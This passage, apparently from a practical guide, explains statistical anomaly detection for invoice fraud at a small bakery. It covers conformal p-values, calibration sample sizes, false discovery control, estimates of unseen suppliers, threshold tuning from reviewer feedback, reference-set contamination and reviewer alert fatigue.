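The hardest number to obtain is q, because a company that has discovered two frauds in five years can't estimate how likely fraud is at each novelty score. But it has plenty of familiar invoices, so it can measure how often their scores exceed a given threshold. Suppose the bakery receives 200 familiar invoices a month and can handle eight reviews, six of which it needs for new suppliers. That leaves two for false alarms, so it can tolerate a false-alarm rate of 1%.

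### Turning a score into a p-value

A novelty score of 0.80 has no fixed meaning, since one detector may give it to half of all familiar invoices and another to none. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe a way to put any detector's scores on a common scale. With a calibration set of n familiar invoices held back from training, a new invoice with score s gets the conformal p-value

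p = (1 + number of calibration invoices scoring s or more) / (n + 1)

A low p-value indicates that an invoice is unusual. Suppose the calibration set consists of the seven familiar documents from the bakery's ten emails, with scores from 0.05 to 0.70. Delmar's score of 0.80 is higher than all seven, so its p-value is 1/8 = 0.125. The cleaning firm's score of 0.40 is lower than two of the seven, the egg farm's and the oven firm's, so its p-value is 3/8 = 0.375.

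If the bakery flags every invoice with a p-value of at most a, the chance of flagging a familiar one is at most a. This guarantee requires exchangeability, which means every ordering of the calibration invoices and the new one is equally likely. The score of a new familiar invoice is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, so its chance of ranking first, which gives the smallest p-value, is 1/(n + 1).

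*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) explains that exchangeability is a weaker requirement than independent draws from one distribution. Invoices pulled at random from a drawer are exchangeable, even though removing each one changes what is left. Invoices taken in order of arrival may not be exchangeable. For example, if the bakery calibrates in June, its larger orders in December will look more unusual than they should.

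The p-value controls the rate of false alarms but not of misses, so the guarantee holds even for a poor detector. At a = 0.01, a detector that assigned scores at random would flag about 1% of familiar invoices and only about 1% of unfamiliar ones.

### Why a 1% false-alarm rate takes 299 invoices

Bates and colleagues point out that this guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a company might have collected, but each company has only one. If many companies each calibrate on 99 invoices and flag any new invoice that scores above all of them, their false-alarm rates will average 1%. Some companies will have a higher rate because their sample happened to contain no very unusual invoices.

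To find out how often this happens, consider the score that a fraction a of all familiar invoices exceed. A company's false-alarm rate is above a only if all of its m calibration invoices fall below that score. Each one does so with probability 1 − a, so the chance that they all do is

(1 − a)^m

With 99 invoices, the chance of a false-alarm rate above 1% is 0.99^99, or 37%. The chance of one above 3% is 5%.

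To claim a rate of at most a with 95% confidence, a company needs (1 − a)^m ≤ 0.05, which gives

m ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − a)

For a = 1%, the right-hand side is 298.1, so the minimum is 299 invoices. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (Deng, 2026) gives the minimum for a range of targets.

| Highest acceptable false-alarm rate | Familiar examples needed |
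|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

With exactly 299 invoices, the threshold has to be the highest calibration score. On average only one familiar invoice in 300 will exceed it, about a third of the false-alarm rate the bakery can tolerate, so the detector will miss more unfamiliar invoices than necessary. More calibration invoices would allow a lower threshold with the same confidence.

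Deng tested this method on photographs of manufactured parts, with 150 calibration images and a 10% limit. The threshold was the ninth-highest calibration score, which should give an average false-alarm rate of 9/151, or 6%. Across nine combinations of detector and imaging method, the measured averages ranged from 4.8% to 6.8%. On a second dataset, one of six runs reached 12.3%, which can happen occasionally because the limit is guaranteed with only 95% confidence.

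The share of defects caught was much less predictable. One detector's AUROC varied by only about 0.006 across three random splits of the data, but the share of defects scoring above the threshold ranged from 46% to 88%. A threshold that depends on a few extreme scores can change a lot between samples.

The calculation also assumes that the calibration examples are independent. Fifty weekly invoices from the dairy are nearly identical, so they provide much less evidence than 50 invoices from different firms. Deng recommends treating each independent group as the unit of calibration. If that unit is the supplier, the bakery would need 299 suppliers, which it probably doesn't have.

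### Controlling the share of wasted reviews

A 1% false-alarm rate produces about ten false alarms per 1,000 familiar invoices, whether the detector finds two unfamiliar invoices or two hundred. Reviewers may care more about the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged invoices that are familiar.

In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard way to control the false discovery rate. Given a batch of m inputs and a chosen rate α, the software sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/m. It then flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values.

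Suppose the bakery applies this to its ten emails with α = 10% and a calibration set of 99 invoices. The limit for the k-th smallest p-value is then k/100. The p-values below are invented.

| Document | Truth | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease contract | unfamiliar | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Delmar Racking | unfamiliar | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Oven overhaul | familiar | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Egg farm, faint scan | familiar | 0.15 | 0.04 |
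| New cleaning firm | unfamiliar | 0.22 | 0.05 |

The other five p-values are all above 0.30, so the largest k that works is 3, and the system flags the lease, Delmar and the overhaul. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below α for conformal p-values, even though they all depend on the same calibration set.

A "discovery" here is only an unfamiliar invoice, so even at a false discovery rate of 10%, nearly all flagged invoices could be legitimate.

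Whether the system flags an invoice also depends on what else is in the batch. If a routine invoice had arrived instead of the misdirected lease, Delmar's p-value of 0.02 would be the smallest in the batch. Its limit would then be 0.01, so the system would flag nothing.

In *Beyond Validity*, Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) measured this effect in simulations with a very good detector. The procedure found a single anomaly 75% of the time in a batch of 25 but only 45% of the time in a batch of 250, although the anomaly's p-value was the same. When nine more anomalies replaced ordinary inputs in the larger batch, the figure rose to 70%. A company should therefore fix its batches in advance, for example by day or by week. An agent that must decide on each invoice as it arrives has no batch, so it needs a fixed threshold.

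The guarantee is an average over batches, not over flags, which is a problem when batches are small. On a day with no unfamiliar invoices, any flag is a false discovery, and with α = 10% the procedure may produce one on up to a tenth of such days. If an unfamiliar invoice arrives on only one day in 20, the procedure could work as intended and still raise about two false alarms for every real discovery.

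### When the calibration set is too small to flag anything

With 200 calibration invoices, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. Suppose a company tests 1,000 invoices together with α = 10%. The limit for the k-th smallest p-value is k/10,000, which doesn't reach 1/201 until k = 50. The procedure therefore flags either nothing or at least 50 invoices. It flags invoices only if at least 50 have the smallest possible p-value, or at least 100 have one of the two smallest, and so on.

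Suppose 20 of the 1,000 invoices are truly unfamiliar and score higher than everything in the calibration set. About five familiar invoices will also do so by chance. That makes 25, so the procedure flags none of them. In general, the smallest number it can flag is

k = m / (α(n + 1)), rounded up

To find the 20 invoices without relying on chance, the company would need at least 499 calibration invoices. It could also test smaller batches. With batches of 20 and the same 200 calibration invoices, k is only 1.

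Hennhöfer and Preisach calculate the best any detector could do. With 1,000 calibration inputs, a batch of 1,000 and α = 10%, even a perfect detector finds at most 3.1% of the anomalies on average if the batch contains five, but finds them all if it contains ten. A company can do this calculation before it buys or trains a detector.

### When the detector is the limit

More calibration data helps only up to a point. Hennhöfer and Preisach tested three detectors on eight standard datasets, using batches of 100 that contained five anomalies. With 100 calibration examples, no detector could be expected to find more than 2.6% of the anomalies. With 2,000, that limit disappeared, but 17 of the 24 combinations of detector and dataset still found fewer than 15%. Doubling the calibration set from 1,000 to 2,000 changed the share found by at most 3.3 percentage points, while switching detectors on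 one dataset raised the share from 3% to 25%.

AUROC was a poor guide to which detectors would work. The share of anomalies that scored above 99.5% of the ordinary inputs was a much better guide.

| Dataset | AUROC | Anomalies above 99.5% of ordinary inputs | Anomalies found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 0.998 | 98% | 96% |
| Pendigits | 0.970 | 21% | 4% |
| Satellite | 0.867 | 42% | 34% |
| Campaign | 0.773 | 7% | 3% |

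When very few false alarms are allowed, the share of anomalies a detector finds depends only on the most extreme scores, which have little effect on AUROC. In one simulation, two detectors both had an AUROC of 0.90, but one found about half of the anomalies and the other found almost none. A company choosing software should therefore ask what share of unfamiliar invoices the software catches at a false-alarm rate of 1% or less.

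Stronger guarantees make detection even harder. With 2,000 calibration examples, the false discovery rate for a particular calibration set exceeded the 10% target in a median of 37% of cases across the 24 combinations. A stricter version of the procedure, which aims to protect each company and not just the average one, reduced the 37% to 5% or less. But the median share of anomalies found fell from 10.3% to 0.7%, which would make the detector useless for most companies.

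### Limits on the false alarms in one batch

In the example with ten emails, one of the three flagged documents was familiar, so the share of false discoveries was 33%, despite the 10% target, which applies to the average over many batches. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) gives a method for calculating an upper limit on the share in a single batch, which holds with a chosen probability such as 90%.

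The method works because the p-values of familiar inputs depend only on how their scores rank, so a computer can simulate them with random numbers. It generates many batches in which every input is familiar and counts how many p-values fall below each threshold. It then draws a curve that lies above these counts at every threshold in 90% of the simulations. Dividing the height of the curve by the number of inputs flagged gives the limit on the share of false alarms. If the curve's height is 25 familiar invoices at some threshold and the system flags 60 invoices, at most 42% of the flags are false alarms.

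Because the limit holds at all thresholds at once, a company can choose its threshold after looking at the results. The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee doesn't allow this. In an experiment on selecting drug candidates, Song and colleagues imitated an analyst who starts at α = 5% and raises it until the procedure selects at least 5% of the candidates. The actual share of false discoveries was higher than the final α but stayed below their limit. In a related test, the limit held at every threshold in 92 of 100 runs, close to the intended 90%.

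This flexibility makes the limit loose at any single threshold, so a company that always uses the same threshold could get a tighter limit. The method also requires exchangeability.

### Comparing an invoice with similar ones

As with layouts, a comparison with all suppliers can miss an invoice that is strange only for its sender. Suppose the egg farm, which usually bills about $200, sends an invoice for $900. If 60 of the bakery's 200 calibration invoices are for $900 or more, the p-value is 61/201 = 0.30, and nothing looks wrong. If the bakery uses only the egg farm's 12 calibration invoices, none of which reaches $900, the p-value is 1/13 = 0.08. This is the lowest p-value that 12 invoices can give, so a $90,000 invoice from the farm would also get 0.08.

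Localised p-values are a compromise that uses the whole calibration set but gives more weight to invoices that resemble the new one in some chosen respect, such as the type of supplier. The weighting leaves less evidence behind each p-value, because invoices with little weight contribute little. Calculating the p-value as a simple weighted count also loses the guarantee on false alarms.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization*, restore the guarantee with a second ranking. They compute the weighted count for the new input and for every calibration example, then rank the new input's count among the others. To make up for the lost evidence, they also use the other inputs in the batch, adjusting for the chance that some of them are novel.

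The method was tested on hourly bicycle rentals, where a count that is normal at 8 a.m. would be strange at 3 a.m. With a target false discovery rate of 20%, it found 57% of the artificial anomalies, compared with 26% for ordinary conformal p-values. An earlier localised method found 39%, but its false discovery rate was 24%.

On house prices, the new method found 79% of the anomalies and the ordinary method found 57%. This test was fairly easy, because the anomalies were defined as the sales with the largest scores under a model trained on all the data, and the detectors used the same kind of score. Still, the bicycle result suggests that a company with many suppliers could benefit from comparing each invoice mainly with those from similar suppliers.

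### When familiar invoices change

All these guarantees fail if familiar invoices stop resembling the calibration set. Suppose the scores of familiar invoices follow a bell curve and the bakery sets its threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate. If rising prices or new accounting software push the scores up by one standard deviation, the rate rises to 9%. If the scores fall instead, false alarms become rarer, but the system is more likely to miss an unfamiliar invoice whose score has also fallen.

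In *Benchmarking Anomaly Detection Across Heterogeneous Cloud Telemetry Datasets*, Islam and Miranskyy (2026) show that a fixed threshold can fail badly. They trained detectors on the first 70% of each set of measurements from computer systems, set the thresholds on data from that period, and tested on the remaining 30%. An ideal detector scores 100, a detector that never flags anything scores 0, and many false alarms make the score negative.

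A neural network scored 95 on a recording from an application whose normal behaviour stayed the same. The same type of network scored −159 on a recording from another application. It flagged the real anomalies, but it also kept flagging normal measurements because they had drifted away from the training data.

Islam and Miranskyy conclude that no single fixed threshold can work after such a shift, whatever the detector, but one detector did much better than the others in their own tests. Across all the recordings from the second application, the four neural networks scored between −3,235 and −8,292, while Isolation Forest, an older method that measures how easily random cuts separate a point from the rest, scored 47 with a fixed threshold. It scored 0 on the first application, where the networks did well, so its resistance to drift may come with more missed anomalies.

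If a company knows how its invoices have changed, it can give more weight to calibration invoices that resemble the new ones. In Hennhöfer and Preisach's tests with a mild shift, weighting lowered the median share of anomalies found from 9.9% to 8.1% with exactly correct weights and 5.2% with weights estimated from data. Under a stronger shift, however, ignoring the change raised the median false discovery rate to about 25%, against a target of 10%. Weighting can't help with a layout that is missing from the calibration set, because the set has no invoices of that kind to weight.

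Drift is fairly easy to notice if someone records which flagged invoices turn out to be familiar. If the true false-alarm rate is 1%, 100 familiar invoices would produce five or more false alarms only about 0.3% of the time. Deng recommends considering recalibration after any change to the detector or the production process, or when monitoring indicates that normal scores have shifted. For the bakery, such changes would include a new scanner or text-recognition program.

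The new calibration set should contain only invoices that someone has verified, since a few undetected forgeries with high scores could raise the threshold enough to let similar ones through. The bakery also needs 299 familiar invoices in the set before it can claim a 1% false-alarm rate with 95% confidence. At 200 familiar invoices a month, collecting them takes about six weeks.

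## Noisy novelty flags in the first months of use, and how to tune them

Six weeks of invoices may be enough to calibrate a threshold, but many of the bakery's suppliers will not have sent a bill by then. When one of them does, the detector will treat its invoice as if it came from a company the bakery has never dealt with.

### Why most early flags are harmless

Suppose the bakery installs a detector that flags the first invoice from every supplier, and starts it with an empty reference set. The bakery receives 206 invoices a month. Thirty of its suppliers bill at least once a month, 24 bill once a quarter and 60 bill once a year, with the bills spread evenly over the year. Six more invoices a month come from suppliers the bakery has never used.

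In the first month the detector flags 49 suppliers: all 30 regular ones, eight quarterly ones, five annual ones and the six new ones. By the fourth month it flags 11, and after a year it flags only the six new ones.

Hardly any of these flags are fraudulent. If one invoice in 1,000 is fraudulent and four in ten frauds use an invented supplier, as in the earlier example, the bakery gets about one invoice a year from an invented supplier. Roughly one flag in 600 would be fraudulent in the first month, compared with one in 73 after a year. A $10 review breaks even if one flag in 485 is fraudulent, so the first month's flags are not quite worth reviewing.

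Scores for amounts are noisy for the same reason. If a supplier's bills vary at random, its fourth bill has a 1 in 4 chance of being the largest so far, while its 25th has a 1 in 25 chance. A detector that flags record amounts will therefore often flag bills from suppliers with a short history.

### How many suppliers are still to come

A company can estimate how often it will meet unseen suppliers from the invoices it already has. The mathematician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If n invoices have arrived and N₁ suppliers have sent exactly one of them, then

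P(next invoice is from an unseen supplier) ≈ N₁ / n

The reason is that if the n invoices are put in random order, the last one's supplier is missing from the others only if that supplier has sent a single invoice, which has a probability of N₁/n. The next invoice has about the same chance of coming from an unseen supplier if it is a random draw from the same mix of suppliers.

A company that has processed 500 invoices, with 90 suppliers appearing only once, should expect 18% of its next invoices to come from unseen suppliers, compared with 2% for a company with 20,000 invoices and 400 such suppliers. A detector that flags unseen suppliers would therefore flag the larger company's invoices a ninth as often, even though that company has over four times as many one-time suppliers.

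The estimate assumes that suppliers send invoices at random times, which they don't. Suppose ten of the bakery's 30 regular suppliers bill exactly once a month and each new supplier sends only one invoice. The table compares the Good-Turing forecast made at the end of the previous month with what happens.

| Month | Forecast of unseen suppliers | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29 | 19 |
| 3 | 19 | 19 |
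| 4 | 19 | 11 |
| 13 | 11 | 6 |

The forecast is too high just after a billing cycle ends. At the end of the first month, the ten monthly suppliers have each sent one invoice, so the formula predicts many more suppliers, but the same ten bill again. The quarterly suppliers cause the same error in month 4 and the annual ones in month 13.

Annual bills can also make the forecast far too low. If all 60 annual suppliers bill in January and the bakery starts using the detector in February, the forecast for the following January is about six unseen suppliers, but 66 appear. A company that saw few flags in autumn may conclude in January that the software has broken.

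### Letting reviewers' answers set the threshold

Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, describe a method in which people review everything at first and review less only as evidence accumulates. Their terms need translating. They count familiar items as positive, so the "false positives" in their title are misses. Their scores also run the other way, with high meaning familiar. In the terms used here, the method works like this:

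1. The threshold starts below every possible novelty score, so the system flags every item and a person labels it familiar or unfamiliar.
2. For each higher threshold, the system estimates the miss rate, which is the share of unfamiliar items that would score too low to be flagged.
3. It adds a safety margin to each estimate, to allow for the small number of unfamiliar items seen so far.
4. It adopts the highest threshold at which the estimate plus the margin stays within a limit, such as 5%. If no threshold qualifies, people keep reviewing everything.
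5. Once some items go unflagged, a person still checks a random share p of them (20% in the experiments).

Without the random checks, nobody would learn of a miss. If people check a random fraction p of the unflagged items, each unfamiliar item they find counts 1/p times in the estimate, because it also represents items nobody checked. For example, if people find 95 unfamiliar items through flags and one more by randomly checking 20% of the unflagged items, that one counts as five, and the estimated miss rate is about 5%.

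While people are still reviewing everything, the margin used in the experiments is

ψ = 0.5 √( [log log(0.75N) + log(1/δ)] / N )

where N is the number of unfamiliar items found so far and δ, set to 0.2, is the accepted chance that the margin fails. The system recalculates after every item, and an ordinary confidence interval that somebody consults thousands of times will eventually be wrong. The log log term allows for this repeated checking. In the tests, a version with no margin broke the 5% limit.

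The margin falls to 5% when N reaches about 330, so the threshold can't be changed before then. In simulations with different shares of unfamiliar items, the margin took slightly longer to reach 5%.

| Share of items that are unfamiliar | Items before the threshold first moved | Unfamiliar items among them |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,770 | 354 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 355 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 353 |
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 354 |

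A company that receives 20,000 invoices a month, 2% of them from unseen suppliers, would find 354 unfamiliar ones in under a month. The bakery, with six unfamiliar invoices a month, would need almost five years. Getting close to the best possible threshold takes much longer. With 2.5% unfamiliar items, the miss rate came within one percentage point of the limit only after about 93,000 items.

On a standard set of image benchmarks, detectors with a fixed threshold that flags 5% of familiar images miss between 60% and 96% of unfamiliar ones. Vishwakarma and colleagues' method kept misses at or below 5% while flagging a smaller share of familiar images over time.

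They chose the constants in the formula above by simulating coin tosses, so their proof covers only a more cautious margin than the one they tested. With 1,000 candidate thresholds and the same δ, the proved margin would need about 16,600 unfamiliar items before the threshold could move, about 50 times as many as the tested margin.

The proof also assumes that neither familiar nor unfamiliar items change over time. For changing conditions, Vishwakarma and colleagues suggest estimating the miss rate from a window of only the most recent unfamiliar items. If the estimate minus the margin exceeds the limit, this signals that a new kind of unfamiliar item has appeared, and the system can go back to flagging everything. A short window detects the change sooner but keeps the margin permanently wide. Their windows held 5,000 items or more, and the bakery would take about 70 years to get that many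 new suppliers.

The method limits misses but not false alarms, unlike the calibration methods in the previous section. If the bakery's usual invoices start to look less familiar, the threshold doesn't change, so reviewers get more flags.

### Learning the score as well

A safe threshold on a poor score still flags many familiar items. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) therefore also uses the reviewers' labels to improve the score. Each time reviewers have found enough new unfamiliar items (100 at first, up to 1,000 later), the system trains a small neural network to separate them from a fixed collection of familiar ones. It then finds a safe threshold for the new score, using the same kind of margin, and adopts the score only if it clearly flags fewer familiar items.

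ASAT starts more slowly than the method with a fixed score, because changing the score requires a wider margin, but later overtakes it. In tests that started from the energy score, the share of familiar images left unflagged rose by over 40% with ASAT, and misses stayed under 5%. An ordinary classifier trained on the same labels exceeded the 5% limit.

A simulation of 100,000 items, 20% of them unfamiliar, shows how much a strict limit costs.

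| Limit on misses | Items before the threshold first moved | Familiar items left unflagged at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66,004 | 50% |
| 5% | 2,534 | 87% |
| 10% | 672 | 94% |
| 20% | 209 | 98% |

Even with the 5% limit, people labelled between 36,000 and 60,000 of the 100,000 items, depending on how many unflagged ones they checked. The bakery can handle eight reviews a month. If its scores overlapped as much as those in the simulation, it would have about 66 a month once the system had settled: six for new suppliers, 25 for false alarms and 35 for random checks.

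Yamada and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their guarantee applies to a variant that trains a new score, then keeps the old one running while it collects new items, and uses only those items to set the new threshold. The experiments used a simpler version that reuses the training items to set the threshold. The guarantee also requires stable conditions. When the unfamiliar images changed halfway through a test, ASAT at first missed more of them than the method with a fixed score, because its score had been trained on the old ones. They tested only semantic shifts, so their results don't cover redesigned invoices from known suppliers.

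They also assume that reviewers never make mistakes. That is reasonable when the question is whether a supplier is on file, but a good forgery fools people too. If a reviewer labels an invoice forged in the mill's name as familiar, the estimate of misses leaves it out, and the system looks safer than it is.

Small companies can still start strict, relax the detector when evidence supports it, and check some unflagged items at random. The bakery could send test forgeries through its own system instead of waiting years for real ones. If the detector flags 59 out of 59, the bakery can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of forgeries of that kind. The test doesn't measure how well the detector catches tricks that nobody at the bakery thought of.

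### Reducing the noise by simpler means

The quickest remedy is to load past suppliers before switching the detector on. If the bakery loads its last 13 months of invoices, even the annual suppliers are familiar from the first day, and the first month's flags drop from 49 to six. But those invoices may include undetected fraud and unverified bank accounts. The bakery can load names and layouts freely, but it should mark an account as verified only if someone has confirmed it with the supplier.

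A company can also run the detector silently at first, recording its flags without showing them to anyone. *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) recommends such a "quiet period" of normal operation for choosing settings that give the desired rate of false alarms. For the bakery, it would show how many reviews each threshold would have caused. But the detector can't stop a fraud during those weeks, and one that goes through may then count as normal. A silent period suits scores for layouts and amounts. Holds on payments to unverified accounts should work from the first day, because they need no tuning.

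Shukla also replaces fixed thresholds with a moving average of recent values. In simulated agent workflows, combining this with a check on several measures at once reduced false alarms from 4.5% to 0.9%. However, nobody in the simulation was trying to exploit the average. With Shukla's default setting, each new value makes up a quarter of the average, so if a supplier raises its bill by $20 every month, the bill is never more than $60 above the average. Over two years, the bill could rise by $480 without a large jump.

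Grouping repeat flags reduces the noise further. If the mill bills weekly and redesigns its invoice, the detector may raise the same flag four times before anyone has dealt with the first. The bakery could treat the four as one case, but it should group flags by both supplier and reason, so that a new bank account on the third invoice opens a separate case.

Thresholds that depend on the amount reduce the number of reviews, but a fraudster who learns or guesses the limit can avoid review by staying under it. They could send three invoices for $1,600 instead of the one for $4,850, or send a few small bills to make a supplier familiar before sending a large one. Applying the limit to a supplier's total over, say, 90 days makes splitting less useful.

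Finally, the bakery can set approvals to expire, because a supplier it last paid three years ago may have closed or changed owners, and a fraudster may have found one of the supplier's old invoices. The expiry period has to be longer than the billing cycle. If approvals lapsed after six months, all 60 annual suppliers would look new every year, adding five flags a month to the usual six. With an 18-month limit, these suppliers would stay familiar even if a bill came a few months late.

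### How an approved fraud becomes familiar

The simplest way to keep a reference set up to date is to add every invoice that the company approves. If one of those is a fraud, the fraudster's next invoice will have a close match in the set and get a lower score, as happened after the bill from Hartwell Mill Services was approved.

A fraud in the calibration set can also hide frauds that look nothing like it, because it raises the threshold. Suppose the bakery calibrates on 99 honest invoices and flags anything with a p-value of 0.01 or less, so a new invoice is flagged only if it outscores all 99. If a high-scoring fraud gets into the set, a new invoice that outscores the 99 but not the fraud gets a p-value of 2/101, or about 0.02, and passes. With 299 honest invoices, it would take three such frauds to have this effect.

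In *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) measured the effect on the threshold by mixing outliers into the data for six image tests, with a target false-alarm rate of 1%. The last two columns show the share of outliers detected and the share detected using the contaminated set.

| Outliers in the calibration set | False alarms | With a clean set | After checking the 50 highest scores |
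|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.17 times | 1.17 times |
| 3% | 0.5% | 1.55 times | 1.52 times |
| 5% | 0.4% | 1.96 times | 1.79 times |

Contamination made the detector quieter and less useful. A company that watched only its false alarms would think the detector was improving.

The remedy in the last column requires a person to check only 50 calibration items, those with the highest scores, and remove only the real outliers. Deleting the highest-scoring items without checking them is a mistake because it also removes ordinary items, and with 5% contamination it raised false alarms to 3.6%. Checking 50 random items and discarding the rest doesn't work here either, because 50 items can't produce a p-value below 1/51.

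Bashari and colleagues assume that outliers usually score high and that nobody designs them to evade the detector. A forgery that copies the mill's invoice scores low, so it would not be among the 50 that the bakery checks. Fraud also makes up much less than 5% of invoices, so it would have little effect on the threshold in a large calibration set. The greater danger for most companies is that a fraudster whose first invoice got through will send a second.

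The best protection is to separate "approved" from "verified". An invoice could enter the reference set only after someone has confirmed the supplier through contact details from another source, or after 90 days without a dispute. During those 90 days, a genuine new supplier that bills monthly would be flagged two or three more times, though grouping can add those flags to its first case. Time alone is also weak evidence, because a fraud can go undisputed simply because it hasn't been noticed.

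The bakery should also record why each invoice is in the reference set, so that when it discovers a fraud, it can remove that invoice and recheck any others that passed because they resembled it. It also helps to keep an older, verified copy of the set. If an invoice looks unfamiliar against the old copy but familiar against the current one, recent additions lowered its score, and somebody can check which ones.

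### What frequent false alarms do to reviewers

All these methods depend on people examining flags carefully, and people become less careful when most flags are false. The closest evidence comes from auditing. Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020), in *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions*, tested practising auditors and found they were less sceptical about a data tool's red flags when it raised more false alarms. Consistently rewarding scepticism made them more sceptical, but not when false alarms were frequent.

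Rewards can even do harm. In three experiments, auditors who were rewarded for investigating a red flag that turned out to be harmless became less sensitive to red flags in later tasks and less willing to report serious ones to their managers (NC State, 2021). The researchers think the auditors saw the reward as a lucky win and didn't want to risk it on another investigation that might find nothing.

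Li, Brazel and colleagues found in *Inheriting vs. Developing Audit Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism* that auditors who had inherited a test were less sceptical than those who had developed it themselves. This is a reason to let the bakery's reviewers help choose the thresholds instead of accepting the software's defaults.

Hospitals have much more experience with false alarms. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of warnings about drug interactions, depending on the health system. The problem doesn't seem to go away with time. According to *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, the override rate for allergy warnings at two large medical centres rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013.

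Overriding an alert can be the right decision. At one medical centre, clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. Clinicians were right to ignore those 44 or so, but the roughly four that mattered were mixed in with them. The centre redesigned the system, cut alerts by 75%, and found that clinicians accepted them more readily.

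Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes of alert fatigue. People may have too much to process, or they may stop reacting to an alert they have seen many times. Research cited in *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* suggests that both play a part. Acceptance fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a patient's visit, and by 10% with a 5% increase in repeated alerts. If the 30% drop compounds, clinicians accept the fifth alert about a quarter as often as the first. The effect of repetition supports grouping the mill's four layout flags.

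The rarity of real fraud is a separate problem that would remain even if reviewers had plenty of time. In psychology experiments where untrained people search pictures for targets, they can miss 40% or more of the targets when 10% or fewer of the pictures contain one, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Experience doesn't remove the effect, which also occurs in radiologists and airport screeners, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

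There is evidence for two explanations of why people miss rare targets. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people decide faster that nothing is there and become less inclined to report a target. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the misses in their 60-person experiment to wandering attention.

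Remedies are hard to find. In one series of seven experiments, researchers tried measures such as pairing searchers and forcing them to slow down. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, increased detection of rare targets, and the bursts also increased false alarms. Flags raised for other reasons may not keep reviewers alert to fraud either. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* found that people missed more of whichever kind of target was rarer, even when the total number of targets stayed the same. A reviewer who confirms six genuine new suppliers a month may be no better at spotting an invented one. Test forgeries with immediate feedback are more promising, provided they resemble real fraud.

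In these experiments, people glance at pictures for seconds, whereas checking a supplier may take 15 minutes and a phone call. If the caller asks the mill about a new bank account, the mill gives the same answer whether or not the caller expects fraud. The results apply more directly to reviews where someone just looks over the page and clicks "approve", so the bakery should give each kind of flag a specific check with a definite result.

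### A higher threshold or more reviewers

When a company has more flags than its reviewers can handle, it can raise the threshold or add reviewers. In the earlier example with 10,000 invoices, the medium threshold flagged 209 invoices, including nine of the ten frauds, and the low one flagged 1,510, including all ten. Suppose, with invented figures, that reviewers recognise 90% of the frauds they see at the medium threshold but only 60% at the low one, because they are tired and rarely find anything. They would catch 8.1 frauds on average at the medium threshold and 6.0 at the low one, which would also cost about $13,000 more in reviews.

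Adding reviewers would fix only part of this. If the bakery split 49 flags between two people, each would have half the work, but fraud would be just as rare in each person's pile. A large backlog is also dangerous, however. *Combining Exploratory Analysis and Automated Analysis for Anomaly Detection* (Shah, Abualhaol and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2013 theft of 40 million customers' card details from the American retailer Target. Target's security systems had detected many of the intrusion attempts, but the analysts missed the warnings because they had too many alerts.

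Raising the threshold increases the share of flags that are fraud only if higher scores are associated with fraud. Layout scores are only weakly related to fraud, so the bakery would lose little by flagging only extreme cases. The bank account check has no threshold to raise, and missing a changed account could cost thousands of dollars. If staff don't have time to check every changed account, the bakery should pay for more hours.

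If the bakery has usable records, hiring people to review the many flags in the first year would be a waste. Starting from an empty reference set, the detector raises 186 flags for first invoices that year, 114 of them for suppliers the bakery already knew. Reviewing those 114 at $10 each would cost $1,140, and loading the old invoices would avoid nearly all of that.

If the bakery raises the threshold to get through the first months, it also needs to set a date to reconsider it. Familiar invoices should score lower as the reference set grows, so the same threshold will produce fewer false alarms after a year. The bakery could then lower the threshold and catch more unfamiliar invoices with the same eight reviews a month. Without a set date, nobody is likely to think of this, because no one has a reason to complain about a detector that rarely raises a flag.
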